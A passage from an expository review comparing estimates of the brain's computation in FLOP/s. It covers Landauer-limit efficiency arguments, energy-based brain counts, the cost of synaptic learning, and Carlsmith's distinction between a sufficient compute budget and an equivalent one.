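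Ma and Guo support their highest estimate, 6.24e18 operations per second, with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At 128 bits per operation, that rate needs at least 2.37 watts. They say the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so it would be running at 79% of the ideal efficiency, which they take as a sign that the estimate is reasonable. However, any lower estimate is also compatible with the limit. Carlsmith quotes a 1998 study in which Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If that is even roughly right, the brain's efficiency is far below 79% of the ideal.

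Sharma (2026) takes an estimate of 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17, from earlier reviews instead of attempting a new conversion, and uses it only to estimate how much machine cognition a civilization's energy could support. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, all the power that humanity now uses would run the equivalent of 2 billion brains. The same power would run 200 billion if the conversion counted one addition per event, and about 170 million if it used Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The calculation also doesn't match bit widths, since the assumed efficiency is for arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer and the brain estimate has no stated width.

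Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics processors have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. In their view, researchers don't yet know which biological details an emulation needs. Researchers can't settle that question by building faster computers, and the answer could change the estimate more than uncertainty about noise or precision could.

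### How much learning adds

Cannell and Sarpeshkar disagree about how much arithmetic a synapse needs. Cannell estimates 1e14 to 1e15 multiply-adds per second for the whole brain, including learning, which is 1 to 10 per second for each synapse if the brain has 1e14 synapses.

Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate, which Carlsmith describes as a lower bound, is 6e16 FLOP/s. It is based on 2.4e14 synapses and an average firing rate of 5 Hz, which works out to 250 FLOP/s per synapse, or about 50 FLOP per event. Sarpeshkar assigns 40 of these to the rise and fall of the synapse's response, leaving about 10 for learning and everything else, so learning doesn't explain most of the gap between the two estimates. At the reference tally, 50 FLOP per event would give 5e15 FLOP/s.

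Learning could require much more computation. At 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, mainly for learning, 1e14 synapses would need 1e17 FLOP/s, 100 to 1,000 times Cannell's figure. Whether this estimate is reasonable depends on whether a program can skip computation for idle synapses.

Suppose a synapse's weight changes according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. The program has to visit the synapse when a spike arrives and again when the receiving neuron fires, which doubles the visits from 1e14 to 2e14 per second. At a generous 20 FLOP per visit, the total is 4e15 FLOP per second. To reach 1e17, each visit would have to take 500 FLOP, or each synapse would need a variable that changes every millisecond and that the program can't update in one step at the next visit.

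Chemical reactions in a dendritic spine might behave this way for a short time after a spike. But as with short-term plasticity, low firing rates should make most of these updates unnecessary. So a budget of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second is probably too high, but nobody understands the brain's learning rules well enough to rule it out.

### A sufficient budget or an equivalent

Two estimates that differ by a factor of 100 can both be right if each is meant only as an amount of compute sufficient to match the brain's performance. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, so is 1e17. Carlsmith uses his figures in this sense.

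Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes four things that the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain could mean. It could be the smallest number of FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, the smallest number for a system that also works like a brain, or the smallest number for a system that engineers could realistically find. It could also be an analogy with how people rate computers. Each meaning can give a different number, and the conversions support them to different degrees.

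| Conversion | Does it give a sufficient budget? | Does it give an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of FLOP per event | yes, if so simple a model can do the tasks | no |
| Izhikevich or Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | yes, on the same condition | only for a model that must have such neurons |
| Updating every synapse each millisecond | yes, but most updates do nothing | no |
| Counting only releases | no, because a program must also work out which spikes succeed | no, it measures the brain's own activity |
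| Averaging over groups | yes, if the merged neurons are true copies | no |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's levels | yes, if the level includes everything that matters | only for an emulation at the chosen level |
| Memory or communication ratios | no | only by analogy with particular computers |

Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar distinction between simulation and emulation. In their terms, a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. In one of their examples, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer convincingly, but when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. Matching a brain's performance on a list of tasks may therefore need far less computation than emulating a particular person's brain.

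None of the conversions shows the minimum number of operations needed. Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, a brain-based estimate of how many operations are enough would also be close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith does not investigate this claim.
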